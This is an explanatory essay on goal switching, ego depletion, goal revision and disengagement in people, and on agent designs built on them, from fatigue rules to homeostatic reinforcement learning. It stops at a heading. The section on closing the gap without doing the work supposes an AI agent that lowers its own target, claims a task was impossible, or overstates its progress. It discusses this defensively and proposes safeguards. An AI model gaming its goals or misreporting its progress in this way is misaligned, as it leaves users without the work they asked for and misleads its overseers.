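Muraven's second paper lists four reasons why people switch goals. The first three are that they have satisfied the current goal, that something blocks it, and that a cue suggests something more important has come up, as when a phone chimes while an author is writing. Nobody ever quite satisfies a goal like career success, so he thinks people mainly check whether they have met intermediate goals, such as passing a test.

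The fourth reason is goal fatigue, the weakening of the suppression of other goals, which he also wants to build into artificial agents. In people, he expects it to depend on how hard and how long they suppress their other goals. He points out that people stop working, making art, playing video games and even taking heroin, at least for a while. They may leave a higher-priority goal for a lower one simply because they have been suppressing the lower one.

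In an artificial agent, a reward or an especially important goal could temporarily override fatigue, perhaps making it worse later. In his first paper, Muraven supports the idea of goal fatigue with what he calls extensive evidence that self-control is taxing and limited. That evidence comes from a line of research he helped to start.

### Does self-control run out?

In 1998 Baumeister, Muraven and two colleagues proposed that self-control draws on a limited resource, so that using it on one task leaves less for the next. They called this ego depletion. In their best-known experiment, hungry students sat in front of fresh chocolate biscuits and radishes. Those allowed only the radishes later gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, compared with about 19 minutes for those who had eaten the biscuits.

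Many researchers reported similar results, and in 2010 Martin Hagger and three colleagues combined the published experiments in a meta-analysis. They found an average effect of d = 0.62, where d is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, this means there is about a 67% chance that a randomly chosen person who has just used self-control will do worse than a randomly chosen one who hasn't, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

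Published experiments can exaggerate an effect if researchers leave unsuccessful ones in a drawer. To avoid this, laboratories can agree on a method in advance and report every result. The largest tests of this kind found much smaller effects, until a recent one that used a longer task:

| Test | Participants | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016), in *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* | 2,141 in 23 laboratories | 0.04 |
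| Dang, Barker and colleagues (2020), in *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* | 1,775 in 12 laboratories | 0.10 |
| Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* | 3,531 in 36 laboratories, of whom 2,461 counted in the main analysis | 0.06 |
| Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Ego Depletion* | 2,078 in 14 samples | 0.31 to 0.35 |

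The 2016 result was compatible with no effect, since its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.07 to 0.15. Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs objected to the task. According to Discover's *The end of ego depletion theory*, they had approved it for lack of a better option and had meant only "Sure, go ahead". They promised their own replication with tasks that really required self-regulation. According to the article, the task was indeed less established than others, but they probably would not have complained about a positive result. Hagger and Chatzisarantis also published a rebuttal.

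Other researchers defended ego depletion with new experiments. The Psychologist reported on two fairly large preregistered studies led by Katie Garrison, whose team called them the strongest evidence for the effect so far. But a success in one laboratory isn't enough. Dang, Barker and colleagues repeated an earlier preregistered experiment that had found a medium-sized effect, and across 12 laboratories the effect shrank to 0.10. It rose to 0.16 when they left out people who might have answered at random.

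Vohs then led the replication that she and Baumeister had promised. Specialists in ego depletion suggested the tasks, and the participating laboratories rated how well each would work, so the result is harder to blame on a badly chosen task. In 20 laboratories, people spent seven minutes crossing out every letter e in a text. For the next eight minutes, half of them continued, while the other half had to check for nearby vowels before crossing out an e. Then everyone tried to trace three figures without lifting the pen or repeating a line, which was impossible for two of them. In the other 16 laboratories, people wrote for five minutes about a recent trip, half of them without using any word that contained an A or an N. Afterwards they answered questions such as how many seeds are in a watermelon.

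People did find the demanding tasks hard. Writing without the two letters seemed far harder than writing normally (d = 3.09), but it made almost no difference to people's later answers (d = 0.01). The vowel rule had a clearer effect. People who had followed it gave up on the figures after an average of 985 seconds, compared with 1,012 for those who hadn't. The difference was 27 seconds, compared with more than ten minutes in the radish experiment.

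Vohs and colleagues calculated that their data were 4.4 times as likely if ego depletion did not exist as if it had an effect size of about 0.30. They chose 0.30 because it was roughly halfway between the 2010 and 2016 results. However, they had excluded 30% of participants, often for making too many errors. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant. The effect was also larger among people who said the first task had tired them. The laboratory of Muraven, a co-author, found an effect of −0.02, but its 86 participants were too few to show much on their own.

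The newest test suggests that earlier tasks were too short. Dang, Xiao and colleagues had people spend 30 to 40 minutes on an antisaccade task, in which they had to look away from a flash on the screen instead of towards it. People then did a second task, in which they had to respond to some signals and hold back on others. Someone who has done the long task does worse on the second task than someone who hasn't about 59% of the time. The results were consistent across the 14 samples, but the effect was half as large as the one in the 2010 meta-analysis.

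This may not be evidence of a limited resource, however. In *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, a reply to further depletion research, Inzlicht argues that strong evidence never supported the resource theory. As his title suggests, people can get tired without running out of anything specific to self-control. After 40 minutes of looking away from flashes, they may be bored or feel that they have done enough.

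A bigger problem for Muraven's proposal is that the experiments tested whether people performed worse on a second task assigned by the experimenter. He wants to copy a different effect, in which people become less able to suppress their own other goals and so switch to one of them. None of the large replications tested for that effect.

### Fatigue without a resource

In 2013 Robert Kurzban and three colleagues proposed that mental effort feels unpleasant because it signals an opportunity cost. People can use their attention and working memory for only a few things at a time, so using them for one task means giving up whatever else they could have achieved. In simplified form,

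net value of continuing = value of the current task − value of the best alternative

On the opportunity-cost account, people should switch tasks when the net value of the current one, after subtracting the value of the best alternative, falls below zero. A student should therefore find an essay more tiring with her phone beside her than with it in another room, because the phone gives her something better to do. Since no resource has run out, a large enough reward for the essay should restore her concentration at once. The resource theory can also explain this recovery, by supposing that people save some of their self-control for important tasks. The opportunity-cost account has a similar weakness, because it can explain almost any switch afterwards by supposing that the alternative had become more valuable, so a fair test has to measure the values before the switch.

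Michael Inzlicht and Brandon Schmeichel suggested in 2012 that after people put effort into something they have to do, they become less motivated to control themselves and more interested in things they enjoy. In 2014 Inzlicht, Schmeichel and Neil Macrae built on this idea, arguing that animals need a balance because one that always exploits the same source of reward misses the chance to explore others. Muraven cites their paper in support of goal fatigue, although they reject the idea of a limited resource, on which he relies.

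Vohs and colleagues also tested the motivational account, which predicts that effort lowers motivation. People who had done the demanding first task reported almost the same motivation for the second task as the others, with averages of 5.25 and 5.14 on a seven-point scale. This counts against the prediction, but performance hardly changed either, so there was little for a change in motivation to explain. A better test would measure motivation during a task as long as the one Dang, Xiao and colleagues used.

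Werner and Berkman (2024) argue in *Motivational Dynamics of Self-Control* that a desire becomes a temptation, and so requires self-control, when its value comes close to that of the goal it conflicts with. People who pursue a goal because it matters to them personally value temptations less and often don't see them as obstacles. They have less to suppress, so they should be able to continue for longer without strain. Muraven, by contrast, expects suppression to weaken during any task, including an enjoyable one. Comparing how often people leave tasks they love and tasks they were told to do, with the same alternatives available, would help decide between the two accounts.

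### What remains of the proposal

If the resource theory is wrong, most of Muraven's account of goal switching is unaffected. An agent can still switch when it has satisfied a goal, finds it blocked or receives an urgent cue. Engineers can also program an agent's suppression of rival goals to weaken over time, whether or not people have this kind of fatigue. But Muraven could no longer argue that evolution has already tested this mechanism in people. He would also have no guidance on how fast suppression should weaken, because experiments disagree about whether the effect exists.

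The rival accounts suggest a different design. An agent that follows the opportunity-cost account needs up-to-date estimates of what its other goals are worth, but it doesn't need fatigue. It would leave a task only for something better, unlike Muraven's agent, which would sometimes leave for something worse. The multiple-goal pursuit model already provides something similar to these estimates, because a neglected goal gains valence as it falls further behind.

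Whether that counts against fatigue depends on how accurate the agent's estimates are. If the agent has overestimated the value of its current goal, its calculations will never favor stopping. Fatigue makes it return to neglected goals from time to time anyway, which is part of why Muraven thinks fatigue would make an AI safer.

### Bold and cautious agents

Computer scientists have studied the same trade-off without using the idea of fatigue. A belief-desire-intention agent has beliefs about its surroundings, desires (outcomes it could pursue) and intentions (outcomes it has committed to). Deliberation takes time and computing power, so the agent's designer has to choose an intention reconsideration policy, a rule for when the agent should stop acting and reconsider its intentions.

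*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a testbed for comparing such policies. A simulated robot moves around a grid and scores points by pushing tiles into holes, while the grid changes unpredictably. Researchers can adjust both the robot and how fast the grid changes. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best policy to depend heavily on the environment.

In 1991 David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested this in a simplified Tileworld. They compared bold agents, which carried out their whole plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsidered at every opportunity. Bold agents earned a larger share of the available points when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents wasted time reconsidering choices that were still right. Cautious agents did better when the world changed quickly, because bold agents kept heading for holes that had disappeared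 and ignored new ones nearby. Performance also depended on how much information the agent had and how reliably its actions worked.

A small calculation with invented numbers reproduces this pattern. Suppose every goal takes 10 units of work. Until the agent reaches it, the goal has a 1% chance of disappearing per unit of time in a slow world and a 20% chance in a fast one. A bold agent deliberates once per goal. A cautious agent deliberates before every unit of work and switches to a new goal as soon as it notices the old one is gone. The last two columns show how many goals each agent completes in 1,000 units of time.

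| Time per deliberation | World | Bold | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Slow | 89 | 86 |
| 0.1 | Fast | 10 | 19 |
| 1 | Slow | 81 | 45 |
| 1 | Fast | 8 | 2 |

When thinking takes little time, the cautious agent does slightly worse in the slow world and almost twice as well in the fast one. When thinking takes as long as acting, it does worse in both worlds. In the fast world, this is because most goals disappear before it finishes deliberating about them.

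An ideal agent would deliberate only when doing so would change its intentions. It can't know this without deliberating, so it needs a signal that a change is likely, and checking that signal should take little computation. Kinny and Georgeff also tried agents that were bold until a particular event occurred, such as the disappearance of the hole they were heading for. These events resemble Muraven's blocked goals and situational cues. Fatigue takes even less computation to check, since it requires only a clock. An agent with fatigue begins each goal boldly and becomes more cautious the longer it continues.

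### A rule in which suppression fades

Muraven gives no formula for fatigue. The following rule is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any experiment. A student is writing an essay with an expected utility of 8, and her other goal is exam revision, with an expected utility of 4. After every half hour she may switch, with a probability that depends on how strongly she is still suppressing the thought of revision. If n is the number of half hours since she started on the essay,

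suppression = 0.8ⁿ

pull of revision = 4 × (1 − suppression)

chance of switching = pull of revision / (pull of revision + 8)

| Half hours on the essay | Suppression | Pull of revision | Chance of switching now | Chance she is still on the essay afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9% | 91% |
| 2 | 0.64 | 1.44 | 15% | 77% |
| 3 | 0.51 | 1.95 | 20% | 62% |
| 4 | 0.41 | 2.36 | 23% | 48% |
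| 5 | 0.33 | 2.69 | 25% | 36% |
| 6 | 0.26 | 2.95 | 27% | 26% |

When she switches, the goal she was pursuing becomes the suppressed one, and suppression starts again at full strength. Because the essay has the higher utility, she tends to return to it sooner. The chance that she returns is 29% after the first half hour of revision and 42% after the second.

Fading suppression can produce the switches to lower-priority goals that Muraven describes only if the student sometimes, by chance, chooses the goal with the weaker pull. If she always chose the stronger one, she would never leave the essay, because the pull of revision cannot rise above 4. Under the opportunity-cost account, she would stay with the essay until revision became worth more than 8.

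If the utilities stay the same, she spends an average of 150 minutes at a time on the essay and 75 minutes on revision. Without suppression, these averages would be 90 and 45 minutes. In both cases the essay gets two thirds of her time, in proportion to its utility. Under this rule, changing the 0.8 affects how often she switches but not how she divides her time overall.

A designer could therefore choose how quickly suppression fades to suit the agent's surroundings. It should fade slowly if interrupted tasks take a long time to pick up again. It should fade faster if conditions change quickly and deliberation uses few resources, for the same reason that cautious agents do better in a fast-changing Tileworld.

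The rule also doesn't account for timing. Half an hour before the essay is due, a student who has been writing for three hours still has a 27% chance of turning to revision. Muraven's exception for important goals would solve this by letting her hold off fatigue until the deadline. But the exception needs a limit, such as a maximum delay. Otherwise an agent could keep postponing fatigue on the goals it rates most important, which are the ones it is most likely to pursue for too long.

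## How people lower a goal or give it up

A student who leaves her essay for an hour to revise for an exam still intends to finish the essay as planned. If the essay is going badly, she can lower her target from 2,000 words to 1,500, or drop the course. Lowering or dropping the goal reduces the discrepancy between the goal and her progress, just as working on the essay does.

### Revising a goal after feedback

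In *How (much) do people revise their goals after success and failure?* (2025), Theobald, Lin and colleagues combined studies in which people had a goal for a task, learned how they had done and could then change the goal. People generally raised their goals after success and lowered them after failure. The further their performance was from the goal, the more they revised it, with an average correlation of 0.51 across 29 results. This correlation was stronger after success than after failure, and stronger when the feedback reminded people of their goal than when it gave only their performance.

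The figure of 0.51 may be too high. Many studies calculated the gap as performance minus old goal, and the revision as new goal minus old goal. Because both measures subtract the old goal, a person who set a very high old goal tends to score low on both. If performance, old goal and new goal were three unrelated numbers with the same spread, the two differences would still correlate at 0.5. Real goals do depend on performance and on earlier goals, so the finding is still meaningful, but the overlap makes the size of the effect hard to judge.

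Experiments that control the feedback avoid this problem. In one that Theobald and colleagues describe, Tolli and Schmidt varied whether people solving anagrams heard that they had succeeded or failed. Positive feedback made people more confident and led them to set higher goals, and negative feedback did the opposite.

Donovan and Williams (2003), in *Missing the mark*, followed 100 college track and field athletes through an eight-week season. The athletes had goals for each competition and for the whole season, and they were more likely to lower either kind after missing it by a wide margin. They were also more likely to lower their goals in the second half of the season than in the first. The multiple-goal pursuit model suggests this is because the same gap leaves a smaller chance of success when less time remains. Whether athletes lowered their goals also depended on whether they thought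 the cause of the miss would last. For example, a runner who blames her build has more reason to lower her goal than one who blames the wind, which may change by the next race.

### Why success raises goals

These results seem to contradict control theory, Carver and Scheier's feedback account. If people coast when they are ahead, they should set lower goals after a success and higher ones after a failure. Bandura's social cognitive theory predicts what most of the studies found. Success increases self-efficacy, a person's belief that she can do a task, and a more confident person sets a harder goal.

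Bandura and Locke argue against control theory in *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited* (2003), saying that people create gaps between their performance and their goals as well as close them. *Prevalence and prediction of positive discrepancy creation* tested this view directly against control theory. Participants did as many or as few problems as they liked on four intellectual tasks, over several trials. It was not unusual for them to aim above their past performance, even after a lot of practice.

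Theobald and colleagues reconcile the theories by asking whether the smaller goals add up to a fixed total. Suppose a student has to summarise 70 pages in ten days. If she keeps to the total,

next daily target = pages left / days left

Her target starts at 7 pages. It falls to 6.7 if she manages 10 on the first day and rises to 7.3 if she manages only 4, as control theory predicts.

Someone learning French vocabulary has no fixed total, so a good day gives her no reason to do less the next. A simple rule that behaves as Bandura predicts is

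new goal = old goal + 0.5 × (performance − old goal) + challenge

If her goal is 30 words and the challenge term is 2, she raises the goal to 37 after learning 40 words and lowers it to 27 after learning 20. If she learns exactly 30 words every day, her goal settles at 34, four more than she learns. Without the challenge term, it would settle at 30.

A control theorist can reply, as Unsworth and colleagues do, that the challenge comes from a higher goal, in this case speaking French fluently. Both sides then predict the same behaviour but disagree about its source. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to find people who raise a goal when doing so serves no higher goal. The reconciliation also needs more testing, because Theobald and colleagues found only three studies of goals that add up to a total, and one of those didn't look at the smaller goals.

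### Why higher goals change more slowly

In a 1982 study by Campion and Lord, many students who missed the grade they wanted on one exam aimed higher on the next, apparently to rescue their grade for the course. They usually lowered their goal for the course only after falling short repeatedly.

This order makes sense, because one bad exam is little evidence about how a whole course will go. Similarly, if the student with 70 pages manages 5 a day for the first four days, her daily target rises to 8.3 for the remaining days. By then she has fairly good evidence that 5 is her limit, and she may do better to settle for 50 pages in total.

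People can also give up a lower goal and keep the higher one it served, because there are usually other ways to reach the higher goal. In *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes*, Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who wants to lose weight but can't keep up regular running. She can walk instead, or change her diet. They cite experiments in which people made more progress towards a broad aim when they gave up an unreachable smaller goal. Dropping the broad aim is a greater loss, since every smaller goal that served only that aim no longer has a purpose.

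Evidence for this reasoning is limited, since few studies measure goals at two levels at once, and some results don't fit it. The athletes lowered their season goals as well as their competition goals. In a 2018 training study by Donovan and others, people who had fallen short lowered their overall goal while working harder on the next part.

### Giving up a goal

Carver and Scheier expected people to withdraw from a goal when their chance of reaching it looked poor enough. Full goal disengagement means giving up both effort and commitment. Someone who stops applying for jobs as a pilot but still thinks of herself as a future pilot has given up the effort but not the commitment.

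Heckhausen, Wrosch and Schulz (2019), in *Agency and Motivation in Adulthood and Old Age*, divide the pursuit of a long-term goal into phases. At first a person weighs several goals evenly. After choosing one, she concentrates on how to reach it and pays less attention to reasons against it. If the opportunity has a deadline, such as menopause for a woman who wants a child, she tries harder and looks for help as the deadline approaches. Once the deadline has passed, she has to stop pursuing the goal, right after trying her hardest to reach it.

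Researchers know little about how people reverse their commitment to a goal. One proposal is that repeated failure brings on an "action crisis", in which the person stops favouring the goal and reconsiders it. *The Seed of Goal-Related Doubts* followed applicants for police training through selection. Failure increased their doubts about the goal at every stage in which they actively took part.

Emotions may also help. Heckhausen and colleagues suggest that anger supports persistence while a goal is threatened but still attainable, and that sadness is a signal to let go. People also protect their confidence that they can reach the next goal, for instance by blaming circumstances. Taking up that next goal is called reengagement. Disengaging is probably easier for people who already have an alternative.

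Riddell and colleagues combined 1,421 results from 235 studies of how people adjust their goals. The table gives average correlations between three tendencies and three outcomes.

| Tendency | Well-being | Distress, such as depression or anxiety | Progress on goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengaging from goals | −0.03 | −0.12 | −0.13 |
| Reengaging with new goals | 0.26 | −0.21 | 0.10 |
| General flexibility about goals | 0.33 | −0.27 | 0.16 |

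All the correlations except −0.03 and 0.10 are statistically significant. People who let go of goals more readily report somewhat less distress but no greater well-being, while people who take up new goals more readily report less distress and greater well-being. Disengagement accounts for only about 1.4% of the differences in distress between people. It is also correlated with worse physical and social functioning (0.16), though this may be because poor health forces people to give up their goals.

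Most of these results rely on self-reports. One questionnaire, the Goal Adjustment Scale, supplied 64% of the results on disengagement and 77% of those on reengagement. It asks people how they usually react when they have to stop pursuing a goal. The answers don't show whether someone has given up a particular goal or whether that goal was out of reach. Optimism correlated at 0.41 with reengagement, so optimistic people may describe themselves as both happy and good at starting again.

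Only about 36% of the studies were longitudinal or experimental. The links with distress remained when Riddell and colleagues analyzed only those studies, but they rated the overall evidence as low to moderate in quality, partly because of signs of publication bias.

### Agents that change their own goals

Computer scientists call it "goal reasoning" when an agent examines and changes its own goals. The version described here comes mainly from automated planning and cognitive architectures and draws little on research on disengagement. Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, considers it useful when designers can't specify the right goal for every situation and a human operator isn't always available. An unmanned underwater vehicle, for example, may be out of contact for weeks.

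In the form known as goal-driven autonomy, a planner produces a series of actions together with the state it expects after each one. Imagine a vehicle that is mapping the seabed and expects to cover 4 km in an hour. As it carries out the plan, it goes through four steps:

1. It compares its observations with its expectations and detects a discrepancy. It has covered only 200 metres.
2. It looks for an explanation. A fishing net around the propeller would account for what its sensors show.
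3. It forms a new goal from the explanation, which is to get free of the net.
4. It ranks the goals it now has. Getting free comes first, and the map has to wait.

This cycle detects discrepancies by comparing the observed state with the predicted state rather than with the goal. If a vehicle has mapped only a tenth of its area, and the prediction for that point was a tenth, there is no discrepancy. The first step is therefore closer to Carver and Scheier's rate loop.

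*Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) tested an agent of this kind, ARTUE, on scenarios from a Navy training simulation. ARTUE performed well, and its planning, explanation and goal management components all contributed. This supports the cycle as a design but doesn't show that the agent needed new goals. A planner might have done as well if its original goal had included everything the designers cared about, such as keeping the ship safe. Freeing the underwater vehicle from a net is a new goal only if its original goal didn't include staying free.

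ARTUE forms its goals from rules, while MADbot (Coddington, 2006) generates them from a model of internal motivations. This makes MADbot more like a person, whose needs lead to new goals.

Goal-driven autonomy has no explicit way to suspend or revise a goal when its plan can't be carried out. Aha and his colleagues therefore developed the Goal Lifecycle, in which a goal passes through formulation, selection, planning, commitment and execution. When the agent finds a discrepancy, it can carry on, repair the plan, make a new one, defer the goal, reformulate it or drop it. Deferring a goal is like postponing a phone call until Sunday, and dropping one corresponds to disengagement in people. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) extends the design by using a single planning method for several stages, including formulation. The agent forms new goals by breaking down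 higher-level objectives, much as people derive lower goals from higher ones.

Research on such agents is still specialised. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes current AI systems as mostly reactive, driven by prompts, preset objectives or reward functions.

### Targets to meet

An aspiration-based agent aims for a target level and has no reason to exceed it. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) presents a planning method for agents with one or more such targets. Each target can be a range, and the agent chooses actions whose expected result falls inside it.

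Suppose a warehouse robot should deliver 10 to 12 parcels. If it recharges first, its expected total is between 0 and 8, depending on what it does afterwards. If it goes straight to the main depot, its expected total is between 14 and 30. Neither range overlaps the target, so the method shifts the target just far enough to fit each one, giving 6 to 8 for recharging and 14 to 16 for the depot. If the robot chooses between the two actions with equal probability, its expected total is still 10 to 12. A robot that maximised deliveries would go to the depot and aim for 30.

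The target also has to change as events unfold. Suppose the robot's target is an average of exactly 10 parcels, and its next action is equally likely to lead to a good situation, where it can deliver 10 to 40 parcels, or a bad one, where it can deliver 0 to 20. Before it acts, the average it can achieve ranges from 5 to 30, and 10 is a fifth of the way up that range. For a single quantity, one rule is to keep the target at the same relative position in the new range. The target then becomes 16 in the good situation and 4 in the bad one, which average 10.

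The robot therefore lowers its target after bad luck, as the athletes did after a bad race. Under the rule, it must also raise the target after good luck by enough to compensate, and it can't lower the target just because the work is hard. The weakness is that the robot meets its target only on average. In half of these cases it aims for 4 parcels, which doesn't help much if someone needs 10 today.

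### Closing the gap without doing the work

An agent that could freely set its own goals could meet any of them by lowering it to what it had already achieved. Suppose its goal is 10, it has reached 4, and it closes the gap in whichever way carries the smallest penalty. If each unit of work carries a penalty of 1 and lowering the goal carries none, the agent lowers the goal to 4 and stops. It will do the work only if the penalty for lowering the goal is more than 1 per unit.

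People lose something by lowering a goal, partly because their higher goals may depend on it. A student who settles for a worse essay, for example, may endanger her degree. In one study in Theobald and colleagues' review, people lowered important goals less after failure, and some even raised them. Feeling determined to reach a goal made no difference in the two studies that tested it, but one of these had only 25 participants.

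People who set an easy target may also fail to enjoy reaching it. In *On Averting Negative Emotion*, participants chose a target return between 0% and 20% and later learned their result. Among those who reached their target but were not reminded of it, people who had set a low target were more disappointed than people who had set a high one, with average ratings of 5.42 and 3.14. A reminder removed this difference. Low targets thus seem to satisfy people mainly when they remember them, and a program that stores its current target always has that reminder.

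A designer can remove the incentive to lower a target by still scoring the agent against the original. The agent could plan with a more realistic target, but would gain nothing by choosing an easy one. The designer could also let the agent revise only its lower-level goals. Muraven wants changes in an agent's goals to depend on their overall implications for the agent as well as their immediate value, which would make it harder to drop a subgoal merely because it had become unpleasant.

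*R-HTN* (2026) describes planning agents with built-in directives, such as staying out of a red zone. One kind of agent checks whether its next few actions would take it into the zone. If so, it repairs the plan by finding a route that avoids the zone and still achieves the user's goal, so neither the directive nor the goal changes.

People can also supervise how an agent revises its goals. In *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (2024), a human trainer who disagrees with the agent's choice of goal can suggest another. The system then adds an exception to its rules so that it follows the trainer's preference in similar situations. The test was a simulation of urban search and rescue, where giving up a goal too early could leave someone without help.

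A designer could also require evidence before the agent lowers a goal, such as repeated failure and an explanation for it. Goal-driven autonomy already produces explanations, but an agent that benefits from giving up has an incentive to conclude that the task was impossible. Someone else would have to check the explanation, or the agent would have to predict what it should observe if the explanation were true.

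Forbidding all revision would be a mistake, because the agent would keep working on hopeless tasks. An agent with a fixed goal can also still close the gap between that goal and the state it perceives by overestimating its progress. To prevent that, the designer has to measure progress in a way that the agent can't alter.

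## Drives and set points in learning agents

A robot can't recharge its battery by lowering its target charge, and it stops working when the battery runs out. A need like energy therefore has a reference value, or set point, that the robot can't simply revise. Researchers have built reinforcement learning agents that get all their reward from closing the gap between a need's current level and its set point. The idea comes from physiology, not from research on how people manage their goals.

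### From Hull's theory to a reward formula

In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that animals act to reduce drives. In his theory, a need was a departure from the body's best state, the drive was the resulting push to act, and whatever reduced the drive was rewarding. It dominated research on motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, but some facts didn't fit it. Animals eat before they run short of food. People work for money, which by itself satisfies no bodily need. And animals do not find food rewarding when an experimenter puts it straight into a vein.

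Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, rebuilt Hull's theory with modern learning algorithms. Homeostasis means keeping variables such as temperature and blood sugar close to their set points. The drive is a single number for how far all of them are from those points together:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

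Here h₁ is the present value of the first variable and h₁* its set point, and the exponents n and m shape the drive. The reward for an action is the fall in drive that it causes:

reward = D before − D after

When n and m both equal 2, the drive is the straight-line distance from the agent's state to its set points. The 2014 paper mistakenly gives 1 and 1 for this case, and *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) corrects the error. Suppose an agent is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water, so its drive is √(9 + 16) = 5. One unit of food lowers the drive to √20, or 4.47, for a reward of 0.53. One unit of water instead lowers it to √18, or 4.24, for a reward of 0.76. The table shows how the two rewards change with the deficits.

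| Short of food by | Short of water by | Drive | Reward for a unit of food | Reward for a unit of water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 5.00 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.24 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0 | 3.00 | 1.00 | −0.16 |
| 3 | 10 | 10.44 | 0.24 | 0.95 |

Water is initially worth more to the agent than food, then the two are worth the same, and once the agent has drunk enough, more water reduces its reward. These priorities shift without anyone changing a weight. In the weighted sum for the warehouse robot, by contrast, another parcel always added 0.7. The last row shows that needs compete, since the same unit of food is worth less than half as much to a very thirsty agent as to a moderately thirsty one. Keramati and Gutkin give the example that people don't play chess when they are hungry.

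How strongly priority shifts depends on the exponents. If both are 1, the drive is the sum of the deficits, so every unit of relief gives a reward of 1 and neither need takes priority. With n at 4 and m at 2, the reward in the first row is 1.87 for food and 5.63 for water, three times as much. Keramati and Gutkin need n to be larger than m, and m larger than 1, to reproduce known animal behaviour. With straight-line distance, where n and m are both 2, an agent whose only need is food gets a reward of 1 per unit whether it is short by 3 or by 10, but rats work harder for food when they are hungrier. Making n larger than m and m larger than 1 also makes the agent avoid risk, because one large deviation raises the drive more than several small ones.

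For small steps, the straight-line reward on each need is proportional to its deficit, just as valence in the multiple-goal pursuit model is proportional to distance when two goals are equally important. Research on rats and thermostats thus led to nearly the same rule for ranking gaps as research on people making class schedules.

### Why seeking reward keeps the agent stable

An agent that maximises reward might still neglect its body. Keramati and Gutkin prove that with this definition of reward it won't, provided that it discounts the future. Let γ now be the discount factor for one step of delay, not time sensitivity as in the multiple-goal pursuit model. Then

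total discounted reward = starting drive − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive

The formula follows from writing out the rewards in sequence. Each intermediate drive is subtracted at the end of one step and added back, multiplied by γ, at the start of the next, which leaves −(1 − γ) times that drive. Since the starting drive is fixed, the behaviour with the highest reward also has the lowest drive over time.

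Take two ways of getting from a drive of 5 to a drive of 0 in three steps:

| Drive along the way | Discounted drive (γ = 0.9) | Discounted reward (γ = 0.9) | Reward without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 1, 0 | 2.9 | 4.71 | 5 |
| 5, 8, 4, 0 | 11.6 | 3.84 | 5 |

With discounting, the agent takes the first path. Without it, both paths earn 5, so the agent has no reason to avoid the second path, where its drive rises sharply before it falls. Removing discounting can stop an agent from neglecting a distant deadline, but it would be a mistake here because the agent is rewarded for changes in its drive. If the designer penalised the drive itself at every step, a task of fixed length would not need discounting, because the drives on the second path add up to more.

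The proof also requires every path to end at the set point, since any drive left over would count differently in the two totals. In addition, the agent's estimate of how an outcome will affect its body must be right on average. Keramati and Gutkin assume that animals make this estimate for food and water by taste and smell, before digestion has changed anything. This would explain why food injected into a vein is not rewarding, and why thirsty animals in one experiment learned to peck a key for water in the mouth but not for the same amount delivered to the stomach. It would also explain the appeal of saccharin, which tastes like a source of energy but contains none.

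A biased estimate makes the agent overshoot its set point. Keramati and Gutkin model very tasty food by adding a fixed bonus T to its reward. If the drive is the squared deviation of one variable from its set point and each portion adds K units, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). An agent with a set point of 10, portions of 1 unit and a bonus of 4 eats as though its set point were 12. An artificial agent would overshoot in the same way if its designer added a small bonus for visiting the charger, perhaps to speed up training.

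Learning also deals with Hull's problem of animals that act before any need arises. In one experiment, rats saw a signal before each daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the rats got the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent that could warm up or do nothing learned the same response because future deviations count in its total, whereas a thermostat reacts only after the room gets cold.

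The agent also has to learn which states are dangerous without dying in them. In a simulation with a single variable, Keramati and Gutkin started the agent 30 units from its set point and let it move one unit up or down at a time. In a million trials, it never strayed more than 40 units from the set point. Every wrong step brought a punishment, and a long run of wrong steps was unlikely from the start. But the agent could always step back, so this result doesn't extend to dangers that arrive in one move, such as a robot driving off a ledge.

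### Bodies that run down

In the 2014 theory, the body changes only when the agent acts, so an agent that reached its set points could then rest forever. Discounting also depends on the number of actions, regardless of how long each one takes. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, removed both limits by letting time run continuously and the body change by itself, and proved that the equivalence still holds. Their version has no final step, so the path does not have to end at the set point as long as the drive stays within bounds.

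The simulated agent lives in a closed two-dimensional space with four resources at fixed places. It can walk, run, turn, eat and sleep. Moving builds up muscular fatigue, which first rules out running and then walking. Staying awake too long leaves sleep as the only possible action. The agent is given its drive at the outset, but not a model of its body or surroundings. One neural network learns to predict how each action changes the body and surroundings, and another estimates the total discounted drive expected from any state.

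After training, the agent could find the resource it was short of. Laurencon and colleagues plotted the second network's estimates across the space for an agent lacking one resource at a time, and the expected drive was lower near that resource. This shows that learning works in principle, but they published no survival times or comparison with another method. An earlier model by Konidaris and Barto multiplied each drive by a priority that rose when a resource was hard to find. Laurencon and colleagues left this out and expected their agent to learn about scarcity from experience.

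*Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) cites a comparison of rewards by Naoto Yoshida and others, who found that rewarding an agent only for capturing food did not lead it to keep its internal state stable. One would expect this, because such a reward includes no point at which the agent has had enough.

### One learner or one for each need

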